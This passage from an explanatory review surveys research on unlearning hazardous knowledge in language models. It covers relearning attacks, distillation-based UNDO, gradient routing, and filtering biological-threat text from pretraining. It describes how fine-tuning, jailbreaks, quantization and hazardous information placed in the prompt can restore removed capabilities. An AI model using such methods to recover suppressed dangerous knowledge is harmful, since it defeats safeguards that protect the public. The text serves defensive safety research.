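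Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a relatively superficial way that is easy to reverse, which would fit the wrappers in the counting experiments. If so, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining, because models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind, and the result changed with a small change to the data. In an earlier version, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it.

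A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. To check that the test can find facts known to be present, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on those the model was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the test detected the hidden facts in this case. It could still fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. It also can't be used for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

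### The same outputs from different weights

Many studies retrain the model on the forget set and measure how quickly the ability returns. To interpret that speed, we need to know how quickly a reference model would learn the same material.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until all three models had nearly identical outputs. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps.

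The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model, while the model that had started from random weights learned it at about the reference model's speed. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Even a perfect target for the outputs therefore left the old ability easy to relearn.

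Fast recovery does not show that the model still stored every detail, because it could have learned some of them from the Korean training text. A model might have lost all its Korean vocabulary but kept an internal organization that makes the language easier to learn. This is a safety problem whether or not any facts survived, because the ability can be restored with less training. Showing that a particular fact survived requires something like Deeb and Roger's split. Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly.

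Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, illustrate both problems with image classifiers. They made CIFAR-10 networks forget one of the ten classes and compared them with ten networks retrained without that class. Their main measure of internal similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' centered activations on the same images, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\mathsf T}, YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\mathsf T}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\mathsf T}\rVert}.$$

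Each entry of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ compares two images, so CKA is close to 1 if both networks treat the same images as similar. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until it recognized at least 90% of test images from that class.

| Network | CKA with retrained networks, forgotten class | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
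|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

All four unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero. With further training, most of the retrained networks also reached 90% on that class, which they had never seen, so recovery alone is not evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning. It is better evidence that the SSD and POUR-D networks recovered sooner than the retrained networks and did much better on the other classes. SCRUB's rapid recovery is probably not real, because its network got every other class wrong and may have been putting nearly all images into the forgotten class.

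The retrained networks' CKA scores with each other ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, and every unlearning method fell outside this range. This is evidence against unlearning having reproduced retraining, but it doesn't show that the networks had retained information about the class, because a low CKA score can also reflect damage. Amnesiac differed most from the retrained networks but never recovered, and POUR-D was closer to them than SSD but recovered faster.

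### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, asked when unlearning in large language models can be reversed. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if brief relearning restores performance on the forget set. This gives four combinations, of which the goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. They used four measures to track what happens inside the model:

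- PCA similarity is the cosine between the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, before and after unlearning. (PCA, principal component analysis, finds these directions.)
- PCA shift measures how far the average activation moves in the plane of the original model's top two directions. Averaging this distance over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- CKA here compares the unlearned or relearned model with the original.
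- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log probability with respect to each weight, so it measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.

The table shows the results of applying gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 forget requests in a row and then retraining it on all the forgotten text. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

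| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned | Mean PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

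At the two lower rates, the model appeared ruined but recovered almost completely, while at the highest rate it did not recover. A single forget request did much less damage, which was also easy to reverse. With a penalty for changing other predictions, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to between 66% and 71%, and relearning raised it to about 77%.

The models were retrained on the same texts they had been made to forget, so we can't tell from these results whether they recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. Some models ended up better on the forget set than before unlearning (83.8% in one case). The extra training on the test texts could explain this more simply than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning may have reorganized the model in a helpful way. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same extra training.

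Retraining on other data also raised the accuracy of a model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to zero. A tenth of the forget set raised it to 67.3%, unrelated text equal in amount to the whole forget set raised it to 65.7%, and the same amount of retain-set text raised it to 75.9%. The unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten documents, but the recovery doesn't prove that the model remembered them. The documents were scientific abstracts and computer code, and accuracy presumably means the share of next tokens predicted correctly. A model can guess many of those tokens from a general knowledge of English and programming, so the retraining may mostly have repaired general ability. Testing a reference model that never saw the documents would show how much of the 65.7% requires having seen them.

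This model's accuracy stayed at 0.03% or below when it was tested with paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, examples in the prompt, and weights rounded to 4 bits. Resistance to prompts is therefore not evidence that forgetting will persist after a weight update, at least in a model that has collapsed.

Xu and colleagues came closest to the goal with WAGLE, which confines unlearning to the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because they did not retrain on any of the forget set, a small part of which had been enough to reverse forgetting in other cases. The damage was also not negligible, since accuracy on the retain set remained 12 points below its original level.

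Within a single model, a large mean PCA distance after unlearning was a good sign that relearning would fail. But no single cut-off distance works across models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77% after unlearning had moved it a distance of 40. NPO at a high learning rate moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 1.3, yet relearning brought it back to 44%, compared with 77% to 80% after gentler unlearning.

### Why some changes come undone, and training on minor components

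A measure of total drift doesn't show which changes relearning reverses. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the drift into directions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used PCA to find directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in the MLP activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, the share of the change along $v_k$ that relearning reverses is

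$$\frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}.$$

For example, if unlearning lowers an activation from 10 to 2 along some component and relearning raises it to 9.2, the ratio is 7.2/8 = 0.9.

Unlearning changed the dominant components most. This is unsurprising, because those are the directions in which activations are largest and most variable to begin with. The more informative result is that relearning often reversed over 90% of the change along dominant components and much less of it along minor ones. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation to training. After $n$ relearning steps, the share reversed is about

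$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\, n = 3$ for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. A component with a hundredth of the variance gets back only 3% in the same number of steps, and would need 100 times as many to catch up. The derivation assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

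Their proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and the top few components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The loss then mostly changes what is left. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be perpendicular to the original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an existing method that removes dominant components from the gradients instead. They evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives accuracy on $V$ before and after retraining on $T$, in percent, for the versions based on MLP Breaking.

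| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With both additions, accuracy after retraining is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU falls by at most 1.3 points. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers accuracy after retraining by 1 to 4 points, and adding MCU to CIR lowers that accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points.

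Xiao and colleagues also tried removing middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones. This gave about the same final accuracies as CIR alone, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. On biology, however, removing only two directions gave a final accuracy of 36.7%, worse than leaving MCU out, while removing four gave 24.3%.

MCU takes little extra compute, since it adds only a PCA to an ordinary unlearning run, but it's unclear whether it removes any knowledge. Xiao and colleagues describe minor components as storing information specific to individual samples. If unlearning disrupts each fact along its own directions, retraining on other facts won't repair the damage, and Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss hidden knowledge in this case. It's useful to know that this retraining attack fails, but the facts may still be in the weights. The main experiments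 don't cover jailbreaks or rounding of the weights, which Xiao and colleagues leave to future work.

### Distilling an unlearned model into new weights

Another approach is to start again from random weights, as Lee and colleagues did with one of the models in the Korean experiment. Developers usually have no reference model to copy, but they can suppress the unwanted ability in an existing model with any standard unlearning method and use the result as a teacher. They then train a randomly initialized student to match the teacher's output probabilities on unlabelled text, a process called distillation. Because the student is trained only on these outputs, it has no direct way to acquire knowledge that they don't reveal.

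Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that pushes predictions on the forget set towards uniform probabilities. In every case, the student was harder to retrain than the unlearned teacher, and sometimes nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the forget set.

A student also copies its teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a poor teacher, which solved 62% of the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8% of those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uniform-probability method. RMU's student relearned faster than the students of better teachers. By the same reasoning, if a teacher reveals hazardous knowledge in response to some of the distillation text, the student can learn it.

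The main drawback is the cost of training a whole new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, while $\alpha = \beta = 1$ reinitializes it completely. The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$, so the procedure mostly shrinks the weights. Shrinking them without adding noise can also work. Distillation then trains the damaged model until it behaves like its teacher, the unlearned model. This restores what the model needs to match the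 teacher's outputs, but it doesn't train the model to recover a hidden ability that those outputs never use.

More damage makes a model more resistant to retraining but takes more computation to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, though UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. For a large commercial model, 60% of the computation used in retraining would still be enormous. However, many developers already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they would need extra computation only for the unlearning step before distillation.

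### Gradient routing

Gradient routing is meant to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can delete it later. Before pretraining, they set aside that part and label some of the training text as hazardous. Training on the labelled text updates only the set-aside weights. After training, the developers delete those weights and usually train the rest a little more to repair any damage.

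Suppose the push from a hazardous topic towards an answer is $(w_1 + w_2)s$, where $w_2$ is in the set-aside part. If pretraining ends with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$, deleting $w_2$ removes the dependence. But if some hazardous documents had no label, training might end with $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 1.8$. Deleting $w_2$ then only rescales the dependence, from 2 to 0.2, and anyone who retrains the model starts from 0.2 instead of 0. Such leaks may stay small, because once $w_2$ supplies most of the correct prediction, the remaining error on unlabelled hazardous text is small and $w_1$ receives only weak updates.

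The procedure adds little computation to pretraining, but developers have to decide in advance what they may later want to delete, and they can't apply it to a finished model. Deletion can also remove useful knowledge if the model has come to use the set-aside weights for harmless subjects too.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to prevent a dependence is never to train on the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their stronger filter removed every pretraining document that contained two or more of these terms, 8.4% of the total. A two-stage version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless.

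The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, according to the paper. Since those 300 million tokens are the sort of text the filter had removed, an attacker using them is teaching the model the subject more than recovering knowledge it already had.

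Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. But developers have to filter before pretraining, so the method can't help with existing models, and adding a new forbidden topic would mean filtering and pretraining again. The models were also modest, as O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless biology it kept, as Barez and colleagues warned for unlearning.

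The models from this study are public, so they can also serve as reference models for hazardous knowledge. Researchers can unlearn biology in the unfiltered model, then compare its activations and relearning speed with those of a filtered model.

When O'Brien and colleagues put hazardous information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. These models had no stored link from the question to the answer, but their output still depended on the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, gave some protection against this and worked well alongside filtering. But none of the tested defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.
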